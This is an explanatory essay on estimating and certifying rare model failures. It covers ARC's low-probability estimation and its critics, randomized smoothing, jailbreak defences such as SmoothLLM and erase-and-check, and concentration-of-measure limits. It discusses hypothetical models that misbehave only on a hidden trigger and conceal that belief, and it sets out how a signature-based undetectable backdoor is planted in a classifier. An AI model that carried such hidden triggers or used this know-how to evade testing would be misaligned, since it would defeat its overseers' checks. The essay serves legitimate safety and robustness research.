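The context prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer. That would be possible if there were only one average to estimate, but the explanation is too short to contain the answers for all possible contexts.

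ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly it means that the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure. Suppose a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator then checks 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2^n, because it has found nothing in the network's structure to imply that the other inputs behave like the ones it checked. If the network really does output 1 everywhere, ARC believes that a short explanation of why exists, and the estimator would need to be given that explanation.

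The argument for the principle is that a pattern too strong to be chance must have a cause that an explanation can identify. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs when a rough analysis predicts 50%. Several parts of the circuit might reuse the same bits, creating correlations that the explanation can describe. Or the output might depend only on the first ten bits and happen to be 1 on slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then list those bits, and the estimator can check each combination. These examples make the principle plausible for simple cases but don't prove it.

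ARC had also conjectured that mechanistic estimation could always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. The speedup exists for several problems, including random formulas, and the counterexample leaves the original principle open.

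Even if the principle is true, someone still has to find the explanation. ARC proposes building it during training by updating it whenever the weights change, and conjectures that this would take at most about as much compute as the training itself. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction, in which the results for random networks are part of the base case. It expects the inductive step, carrying the explanation through training, to be much harder.

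### Training a model to lower the estimate

ARC wants to use these estimates to train models as well as to test them. Ordinary training adjusts a model based on its performance on sampled inputs, so it can't correct a failure that never appears in the samples. Under ARC's proposal, one process adjusts an input distribution to maximize the estimated probability of a catastrophe, while another adjusts the model to minimize it. A separate program, the catastrophe detector, classifies outputs as catastrophic or not.

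The input distribution has to be wide enough to include the dangerous situations. Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake news articles from that year, but the model might detect a mistake, such as the wrong president. Hilton suggests filling in such details at random. If the model checks three details and the testers try 1,000 options for each, only about one article in a billion may be convincing, which is too rare to find by sampling. But an estimator might identify three neurons that each respond to one detail, and infer that the model misbehaves when all three are active. Training could then remove that behavior without anyone having produced a convincing article.

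ARC also suggests drawing inputs by adding noise to ordinary training inputs, or by running a red team's whole procedure for generating attacks. Even if the red team never finds a failure, its procedure may have a small chance of finding one, which an estimator could detect. At the extreme, a distribution that gives every possible input some probability includes all the failing ones, but most of its inputs may be so unrealistic that a low estimate means little for actual use.

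For this purpose, the estimates would only have to be accurate enough to distinguish a model that sometimes chooses a catastrophic action from one that never does. ARC argues that the first model will have a far higher failure probability, because a catastrophic action is too complex for a model to take by accident.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked on this research at ARC for a year, explains why he is pessimistic about it in an essay also called *Low Probability Estimation*. Most of his objections are to the goal, so better algorithms for random networks don't resolve them.

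He first objects that the probability of a failure can depend on facts about the world that the weights don't contain. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the failure probability is (2/10,000)^3, or 8 × 10^-12. But if they always occur together, it is 2 × 10^-4, which is 25 million times higher.

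ARC replies that an estimator only needs to account for such correlations to the extent that the model "knows" about them. If the model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, its weights should reflect this. Matolcsi considers this a reasonable standard for catching a model that plans to do harm. But he expects that a model usually has no information about how often users will trigger its accidental failures. An estimate that meets ARC's standard could therefore be far from the real failure rate, which would make it poor evidence for a probabilistic claim about deployment. He also says he never worked out exactly what ARC means by what a model "knows".

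His next objection is that useful input distributions may be very hard to construct. Someone has to describe a distribution of realistic inputs on which the model might misbehave, without being able to name an example. Hilton's suggestion of randomizing details helps when testers know roughly which details matter, but not when the model misbehaves only if its input contains a signal nobody can produce in advance, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. ARC acknowledges this problem and hopes that more sophisticated methods will solve it.

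Matolcsi also worries that training a model against a flawed estimate may lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's mistakes. For example, suppose a model misbehaves in response to a trigger that appears in one input in 1,000. If training splits the trigger into three conditions that always occur together, an estimator that assumes they are independent will lower its estimate from 10^-3 to 10^-9, while the true probability stays the same. ARC plans to build an estimator that is robust to this, according to its overview *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). An explanation that follows every step of training should, in principle, record that the three conditions have a common origin. ARC hasn't yet shown this for a fully trained network.

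Matolcsi's biggest doubt is whether the method can work at all for a large model. He asks how anyone could estimate the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with a threat to kill the user. A reply could drift towards that ending in many unlikely ways, and if the model can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds. ARC usually replies that it only needs to know the probability as well as the model does. Matolcsi answers that if this means knowing how likely a scheming model thinks it is to see its signal to act, ARC would have to extract a belief that the model is hiding. He sees no reason why tracking distributions through the network's layers would help.

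## Randomized smoothing

A random test provides little evidence about how a model will perform against an attacker, who can look for the failures that the test missed. Randomized smoothing addresses this problem for small changes to an input by using random sampling to support a guarantee about every input within a given distance of a tested one. This requires changing the model. The new system adds random noise to many copies of each input, runs the original model on all of them and returns the most common answer. An attacker can choose the input, but the system adds the noise afterwards, and a small change to the input barely changes the mix of noisy copies.

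Let f be the original model, usually an image classifier. The smoothed model g is defined by

g(x) = the answer c that maximizes P(f(x + noise) = c).

The noise is Gaussian, so each pixel value gets its own random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 is heavy noise.

Suppose f gives answer A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, and gives the runner-up B on a share p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g answers A on every input closer to x than

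R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.64.

### Why a small change can't overturn the vote

Suppose an attacker moves x by a perturbation v of length r. The proof calculates how much of the vote A could lose if f were the least favourable classifier possible.

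1. Adding noise to x gives a cloud of points, X. Adding noise to x + v gives a second cloud, Y, with the same shape but shifted by r. We know that f answers A on a share p_A of X, and we want the smallest share of Y on which it could answer A.
2. Compare how common a point is in Y and in X. For Gaussian noise, the ratio is exp(rt/σ² − r²/(2σ²)), where t is how far the point lies from x in the direction of v. The ratio depends only on t, and it rises as t rises.
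3. The least favourable classifier answers A on points that are common in X but rare in Y, which are the points with the lowest t. Let S be the region of all points with t below some cutoff, and choose the cutoff so that S contains exactly a share p_A of X.
4. No other region with at least that share of X has a smaller share of Y. Compared with S, such a region leaves out some points below the cutoff and adds some above it. The added points must make up at least as much of X as the omitted ones. Every added point also has a higher ratio than every omitted one, so the added points make up at least as much of Y too. This is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about the best way to tell two distributions apart.
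5. Measured along v, X is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the cutoff is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Y has mean r instead, so the share of Y below the cutoff is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). At x + v, A gets at least this share of the vote.
6. The same argument in reverse shows that B gets at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ).
7. A therefore still wins if Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ. Solving for r gives r < R.

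If A has 90% of the vote at x and the attacker moves the image by a distance σ, A keeps at least Φ(1.28 − 1), or 61%. The same move can raise a 1% chance of failure to at most 9%. The 40-bit model had no such protection, because nothing random happened after the attacker chose the input.

The proof uses only f's vote shares at x, so it applies to a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no radius larger than R can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone. For every perturbation longer than R, some classifier has the same vote shares at x but gives a different smoothed answer after the perturbation.

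### Computing a certificate

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their algorithm has an error probability α, which plays the same role as δ in ordinary random tests:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common answer as A.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get answer A.
3. Compute a lower limit on p_A that holds with confidence 1−α, using the one-sided Clopper–Pearson method.
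4. If the limit is above 1/2, report answer A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

The radius in step 4 comes from assuming the worst case for the runner-up, p_B = 1 − p_A. Step 2 needs new copies because the first batch was used to choose A.

Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same answer and α = 0.001. The lower limit is then 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the certified radius is 3.8σ, which is 1.9 for σ = 0.5. If 1% of the copies disagree, the radius falls to about 1.1.

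Larger radii quickly become unaffordable, even for a model that gives the same answer on every copy:

| Certified radius | Agreeing copies needed (α = 0.001) |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | about 300 |
| 3σ | about 5,100 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |
| 5σ | about 24 million |
| 6σ | about 7 billion |

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one photograph from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, using 100,000 noisy copies of it. At that speed, 7 billion copies would take about three months.

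### What the certificate covers

The certificate turns a probabilistic claim about f into a universal claim about g. If f gives an answer other than A on at most 0.007% of noisy copies of x, then g answers A on every image within 3.8σ of x. The guarantee does not apply to f, which may even misclassify x, because a single image has practically no effect on the vote.

A developer who wants the protection therefore has to deploy the vote, which takes much less computation than certification. With 100 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues could make a prediction in 0.15 seconds. Their procedure abstains when the vote is too close to call, which happened on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still make the system abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie.

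Each certificate also applies to only one input. In use, the system may receive an image that an attacker has already altered. A certificate for that image shows that the original gets the same answer, provided the two images are within distance R of each other. That answer may be wrong, since g can mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign and still have a large certified radius.

Euclidean distance is a crude measure of how different two images look. A change of length 1 could alter one pixel value by the full range, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees usually produces a change much larger than 1, although the photograph looks almost the same to a person. The certificate does not cover harmful inputs outside its radius.

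The error probability α limits the chance that an unlucky draw of noise produces a wrong certificate. If a developer certifies 10,000 images at α = 0.001, up to ten certificates may be wrong on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method with no such error, argues that even this rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more noisy copies. However, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of agreeing copies needed for a given radius. With 100,000 copies, it reduces the largest possible radius from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

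Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. This is an average over test images, so it is again a probabilistic claim. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 on ImageNet. Apart from errors in the certificates, no attack within that distance works on about half of the images, but the rest have no useful guarantee. The figure comes from a sample of 500 images, so its margin of error is about four percentage points.

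### The cost of noise

Certifying a large radius requires strong noise, which hides details that the classifier needs. For each radius, the table shows the noise level that gave Cohen and colleagues the best certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.5 |
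| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.0 |

The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves it by a distance of about 194, roughly 100 times the largest radius certifiable from 100,000 noisy copies.

Ordinary classifiers aren't trained on noisy images, so the theorem applies to them but usually gives no useful guarantee. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) used σ = 0.5 to smooth a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Its certified accuracy at radius 0 was 8.4% without training on noisy images, which is worse than random guessing, and 63.4% with it.

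### Distances other than Euclidean

Much of the research on image attacks instead limits how far each pixel value may change, for example to 8 steps out of 255. Changing each of an image's d values by e moves the image a Euclidean distance of e√d. For the standard ImageNet input, √d is 388, so changing every value by 8 steps moves the image by about 12.2. Certifying that distance with 100,000 copies would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white. A Euclidean radius of 1.9 covers changes of only about 1.2 steps in every value.

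Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that using a different kind of noise can't help much. If a noise distribution protects every possible base classifier against changes of up to e in each value, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the values.

Blum and colleagues argue that the noise has to make the original and the altered image hard to tell apart, because otherwise some base classifier could detect the change and vote differently. The permitted changes include at least d/2 shifts at right angles to each other, each with a length of about e√d. To hide a shift, the noise must vary by a comparable amount in that direction, so its variance there is around e²d. Adding these variances and dividing by the number of values gives a variance of around e²d per value.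 They conclude that the usual method, dividing the Euclidean radius by √d, is close to the best that smoothing can do.

The same barrier applies to the distances between these two. The ℓp distances include Euclidean distance, at p = 2, and give more weight to the largest single change as p grows. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that when p is above 2, the largest certifiable radius for a wide class of noise distributions shrinks with the input dimension d at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p).

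Higher resolution doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate stronger noise. If the extra pixels only repeat information, a classifier can average them, so the noise it tolerates grows with √d, as the attack's Euclidean length does.

The barrier also applies only to certificates based solely on vote shares. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites work that obtained larger radii by also using information about how the vote changes near the input.

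### Certified accuracy since 2019

The biggest improvement came from removing the noise before classification. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The certificate stays valid because f in the theorem is the two models combined.

The diffusion model sometimes estimates the noise incorrectly, which distorts the image the classifier receives. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues therefore searched for noise that led to misleading images and trained the classifier on those images. The table compares certified accuracies on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius.

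| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Diffusion model and fine-tuned classifier | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet images, so their 74% has a margin of error of about nine points. The progress since 2019 is clear, but the differences between the last two columns are less certain.

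Methods whose guarantees hold with certainty have also improved. LipNeXt limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, so it can certify an image with a single run. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) lists the certified accuracy of a two-billion-parameter version as 41.2% on ImageNet at radius 0.14. In their own test at that radius, ordinary smoothing of a much smaller network reached 56.1% with 2,000 runs per image.

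The figures in the table above depend on choosing the noise level σ for a particular radius. A developer can't simply let the system choose σ for each image, because an attacker might alter the image to change that choice. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this problem by smoothing the choice of σ as well. One smoothed model picks σ and certifies a radius within which the choice stays the same. A second smoothed model classifies the image with that σ and certifies its own radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and each certificate gets half of α. Sun and colleagues also wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

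On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing. The accuracy results on ImageNet were mixed:

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

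With σ = 0.5, the 10,000 copies used here are too few to certify a radius above 1.6, which is why the result there is zero. Dual smoothing gave useful results across the whole range, but at each radius one of the fixed noise levels did better.

### Faster certificates with weaker guarantees

Lin and colleagues try to avoid running the network on noisy copies at all. Their method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, runs the network once on the clean image and approximates most of the network by a linear function around that image. It uses this to calculate an approximate distribution of the scores under noise, replaces that with a simpler distribution over the answers, and draws 100,000 samples from the simpler distribution. This cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds. For a small network on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, the time fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds.

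Lin and colleagues describe the results as formal guarantees, but the confidence limit accounts only for sampling error from the approximate distribution, not for the difference between that distribution and the network's real behavior under noise, which can be very large. For CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without noise, their method reports a certified accuracy of 85.4% at radius 0, while testing on real noisy copies gives 8.4%. Both figures are supposed to count images for which the network classifies more than half of the noisy copies correctly. Most of the extra certificates therefore can't be valid for the smoothed model that Cohen and colleagues defined, so the method is better understood as a fast estimate than as a sound bound.

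Zargarbashi and colleagues also give up part of the guarantee, but they state what remains. They replace the expensive certificate with a proxy, a cheap test that may sometimes approve an image it shouldn't, and they limit how often this happens on average:

1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled images from the same source as future inputs, and run the expensive certificate on each.
2. Add noise once to each image and record the classifier's confidence in its answer.
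3. Choose the lowest confidence threshold at which few enough of the uncertified images would pass.
4. For a new image, add noise once and approve the image if the classifier's confidence is above the threshold.

The smoothing theorem determines what "few enough" means. Suppose the developer will accept 5% false approvals, with attacks up to a distance of 0.14 and σ = 0.5. An attacker can move a probability by at most 0.14/0.5 = 0.28 on the Φ⁻¹ scale, which is enough to raise 2.7% to 5%. The threshold must therefore keep the false approval rate on unaltered images below 2.7%. With 500 calibration images, the threshold may let through at most 12 uncertified ones. At a distance of 0.75, the limit falls to about 0.08%, and the method needs at least 1,200 calibration images to approve anything.

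At a distance of 0.14 on ImageNet, the proxy approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. It used 51 runs per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of the 51 were for choosing the answer. At a distance of 0.5, it approved 29%, compared with 55%. A developer can run ordinary smoothing's certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. At 0.14, this raised the approval rate to 72% and took an average of 829 runs per image.

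The 5% limit is an average over future images, the choice of calibration images and the noise. It holds even if an attacker alters each image in the worst possible way, but it may not hold if the attacker chooses which images arrive. For example, if one category of images has a false approval rate of 30%, an attacker can send only images from that category. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses such as auditing large datasets, where a limited rate of errors may be tolerable.

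### Smoothing for text

Numerical noise can't be added to words, so a text version needs another kind of noise and another measure of distance. One option is to delete words at random. Suppose a system deletes each word of a prompt with probability 90%, classifies what remains, and takes a vote over many of these copies. If an attacker inserts k words, the deletion removes all of them with probability 0.9^k. When it does, the remaining text has the same distribution as a noisy copy of the original prompt. An answer with a share p of the original vote therefore keeps a share of at least 0.9^k × p.

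With five inserted words, this is 0.59p, so A keeps its majority if it started with more than 85% of the vote. Even a unanimous vote protects against at most six inserted words. However, the classifier receives only about four words of a 40-word question, which may easily leave out a "not".

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a smoothed language model that sorts news articles into four topics. Its certificate limits the number of tokens that an attacker may insert, delete or replace. They report these results for insertions:

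| Inserted tokens | Certified by ordinary smoothing | Approved by the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

An attacker who adds a whole sentence or rewrites the text exceeds these limits. This kind of certificate also needs a fixed set of possible answers. A chatbot can write countless different replies, so its developer would have to certify a simpler decision, such as whether a filter blocks the prompt.

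Erase-and-check is a related method for such filters, but it tries every deletion in a set instead of sampling. To guard against text added at the end of a harmful request, the system runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a chosen limit. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the attacker added no more tokens than the limit, one version is the original request. The guarantee therefore assumes only that the filter flags the original request, and it has no sampling error.

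The number of filter runs depends on where the attacker may add text. Protecting against 20 tokens added at the end takes 21 runs, while protecting against five tokens scattered anywhere in a 100-token prompt takes about 79 million. Checking more shortened versions of a prompt also raises more false alarms, because a harmless question can look harmful when shortened. For example, "How do I kill a process in Linux?" becomes "How do I kill" after a few deletions.

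*SmoothLLM* (2023) applies voting to the chatbot itself. The system makes N copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and gets a reply to each copy. If more than half of the replies show that the jailbreak worked, the attack succeeds. Otherwise, it fails. If each copy defeats the attack with probability s, the vote defeats it with probability

Σ C(N, t) sᵗ (1−s)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

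where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and s = 0.8, the vote defeats the attack 99.4% of the time. Voting can also make things worse. With s = 0.3, the vote defeats the attack only 15% of the time.

The formula is correct, but a developer needs to know s for attacks that nobody has seen yet. SmoothLLM derives s by assuming that the attacker's added text is "k-unstable", which means that the attack always fails once at least k of its characters change. The developer can then calculate how often random changes will hit that many characters. Unlike Cohen and colleagues' guarantee for images, which covers every perturbation within the radius, this one covers only k-unstable attacks, and a developer can't check in advance that the next attack will be k-unstable.

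*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that the assumption rarely holds. In tests with GCG, the gradient-based search for jailbreaks, and PAIR, which rewords the request, success rates fell gradually as more characters changed instead of dropping to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1−ε once k or more characters change. If random changes nearly always alter at least k characters and ε = 0.3, the attack fails on each copy about 70% of the time, and a vote over ten copies defeats it about 95% of the time. At ε = 0.6, the vote defeats it only 37% of the time. Because ε is measured on known attacks, the new assumption can fail for a prompt designed to survive random typing errors.

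## What mathematics says about an adversary and a tiny failure set

The pharmacy's move from Germany to the United States illustrated a general bound: if no input becomes more than K times as common as it was under D, the new failure probability is at most Kε, whichever inputs the model fails on. If D′ is the new distribution and f(x) is 1 when the model fails on x and 0 otherwise, then

new failure probability = Σ D′(x) f(x) ≤ Σ K D(x) f(x) ≤ Kε.

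A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound helps only when K is below 1/ε. An attacker who can type anything can send one very rare question over and over, so K has no limit.

The bound covers an attacker who can only guess. If the attacker draws n random questions from D and sends the most promising one, any given question is at most n times as likely to be sent as it is to come up in a single draw, so the attack succeeds with probability at most nε. With ε = 10^-6, 10,000 guesses give at most a 1% chance of success. But an attacker who studies the model can do much better.

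### Why rare failures can be close to most inputs

Some attackers can only make small changes to an ordinary input, such as putting a sticker on a stop sign. These attacks can work even if the failure set has a probability of one in a million, because when inputs have many dimensions, a set that small can still be close to most of them.

Suppose that inputs are lists of d numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result from the 1970s, concerns the points within a distance r of a failure set. As Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, state it, if the failure set has probability ε, then the share of points within r of it is at least

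Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) + r),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = 10^-6, Φ⁻¹(ε) is −4.75. At r = 4.75 the share is therefore at least Φ(0), which is one half.

| Failure probability | Distance that reaches half of all points | Distance that reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3.09 | 5.42 |
| 10^-6 | 4.75 | 7.08 |
| 10^-9 | 6.00 | 8.32 |
| 10^-12 | 7.03 | 9.36 |

These distances don't depend on the number of dimensions, d, but the length of a typical point is about √d. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, and a typical point in that many dimensions has a length of about 388, so a change of 4.75 is only 1.2% of that length.

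Among failure sets of equal probability, a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, stays farthest from the other points. A typical point is 388 from the centre, but in any given direction it is rarely more than 3 from the centre. A half-space whose boundary is 4.75 from the centre contains a millionth of the probability, and a typical point can reach it by moving about 4.75 towards it. Any other failure set with the same probability is within that distance of at least as many points.

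### No errors in 20 million tests

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied this effect on a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to decide which sphere the point is on.

After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then used its gradients to search for errors, moving only along the sphere, so D could have produced every point they tried. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors an average of 0.18 away. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

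They also proved that, for any model, the average distance to the nearest error can't be much more than −Φ⁻¹(ε)/√d. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 10^-7, this limit is about 0.23, so the network was already fairly close to the best possible. Lowering the error rate to 10^-20 would only raise the limit to 0.41.

A model with no errors at all escapes the limit, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one. It computes

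α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation, and chooses the outer sphere if the sum is above 1. It is always right if every α is between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 coefficients were in this range. After training on only one million, 325 were outside it, yet this second version also made no errors on 20 million random points. The researchers estimated its error rate at about 10^-20.

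The wrong coefficients rarely matter because a random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates. The sum is then close to the average coefficient, in which high and low values cancel out. But an attacker can choose a point whose length is all in one coordinate. If that coordinate's coefficient is 1.2, a point on the inner sphere gives a sum of 1.2, and the network classifies the point as outer. The universal claim is true only for the first version, but no feasible number of random tests could distinguish it from the second.

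### Inputs made of many parts

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every "concentrated" space. In such a space, any set with at least half of the probability is close to nearly all the other points. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, one small change can turn half of all inputs into errors, and two small changes can do the same for nearly all the rest.

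One example is an input made of n independent parts, with distance measured by the number of parts changed. McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, implies that the average number of changes needed to reach a failure is at most

√(n ln(1/ε)/2).

For ε = 10^-6, the bound is 83 parts for an input of 1,000 parts and about 2,600 for an input of a million. The bound is weak for short inputs and extremely rare failures. For the 40-bit model with one bad string, it gives 24 bits. The true average is 20 bits, which is half the input and so not a small change.

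The same reasoning applies to training data. Suppose training on a million randomly drawn examples produces a bad model one time in a million. An attacker who sees the examples can get a bad model by replacing, on average, at most about 2,600 of them, and the replacements can all have correct labels.

These theorems prove that a nearby failure exists, but an attacker still has to find it. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can do so in polynomial time if the input's parts are independent and the failure probability is at least one over some polynomial in n. The result doesn't cover failure probabilities that shrink exponentially with n, as in the 40-bit model, and the search may be infeasible in those cases.

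### Real data are not Gaussian noise

Real images are very different from lists of independent random numbers. This matters a great deal for the theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), which applies even to classifiers that are always right on unaltered images. It assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that the classifier assigns less than half of all possible images to the class in question. A random image from the class is then either misclassified or within a distance r of an image that gets a different answer, with probability at least

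1 − U e^(−πr²) / (2πr).

U is the highest density of the class divided by the density it would have if it were spread evenly over all possible images. With U = 2 and r = 1, the probability is at least 98.6%. But if each pixel in a class of 784-pixel images stays within half of its range, U is at least 2^784, and the formula gives no guarantee until r reaches about 13. The largest possible change to such an image is 28.

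Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a classifier can withstand small changes to its inputs only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a tiny part of the input space, whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Such a classifier exists if every class is concentrated in this way and the regions are far enough apart. They point out that people recognize images despite small changes, which suggests that natural images may be concentrated enough. Their proof doesn't give a general way to find the classifier.

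Measurements on real images support this reply. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for possible failure sets that lie far from most other images. For most settings, they found that concentration allows much more robustness than the best networks had achieved. Prescott and colleagues later improved the search. They estimated that an imperfect classifier could withstand every change of up to 8 steps out of 255 in each pixel value on more than 93% of CIFAR-10 photographs. The earlier method had given an estimate of about 82%.

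But real networks are still easy to attack. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, which changed the number of pixels but kept the content the same. At higher resolutions, each class occupied an exponentially smaller part of the space, so the assumptions of the impossibility theorems became less realistic. Attacks still became easier, even against networks designed to resist them. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the data's geometry or the networks' design.

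The theorems therefore don't prove that every image classifier is easy to attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the result for spheres "a warning about geometry". The warning applies directly to tests that add Gaussian noise to an image, because the inputs are then Gaussian. If one noisy copy in a million fails, at least half of the noisy copies are within 4.75 noise standard deviations of a failure. With a standard deviation of 0.01, that distance is less than 0.05.

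### Backdoors that no test can find

Someone can also build a tiny failure set into a model on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. It could then sell this service to applicants.

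The backdoor uses a digital signature. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature. The company does the following:

1. Generate a secret key and a public key.
2. Train an honest classifier.
3. Add a routine that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and checks the signature with the public key.
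4. If the signature is valid, give the answer the company wants. Otherwise, give the honest classifier's answer.

Suppose the signature has 256 bits and each message has only one valid signature. A random input then triggers the backdoor with probability 2^-256, or about 10^-77. The model passes every random test, and the probabilistic claim is true for any tolerance a tester would set. Yet every input is close to one that fails. In a photograph, the signature could go in the last bits of 256 pixel values, which changes the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.06.

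A tester who found an input on which the backdoored and honest models differ would also have found a valid signature. If forging signatures is infeasible, so is finding such an input, even for a tester who has the model's weights. Seeing the company's altered inputs doesn't help anyone alter a new input.

A tester with the weights might still notice the signature-checking routine. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore describe a second backdoor, for a type of network that has one hidden layer and random first-layer weights that stay fixed during training. The company draws those weights from a distribution that looks normal but contains a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to any input reverses the network's decision. The researchers proved that if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient tester can distinguish this network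 from one without a backdoor, even with all the weights and training data. In this version, though, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key.

Their proofs for this hidden type of backdoor cover only simple networks, not large models whose developers train every layer. But they present such backdoors as an obstacle to certifying a finished model. Even if an ideal training method always produced robust classifiers, an untrusted company might be able to deliver a backdoored classifier that looks exactly the same.

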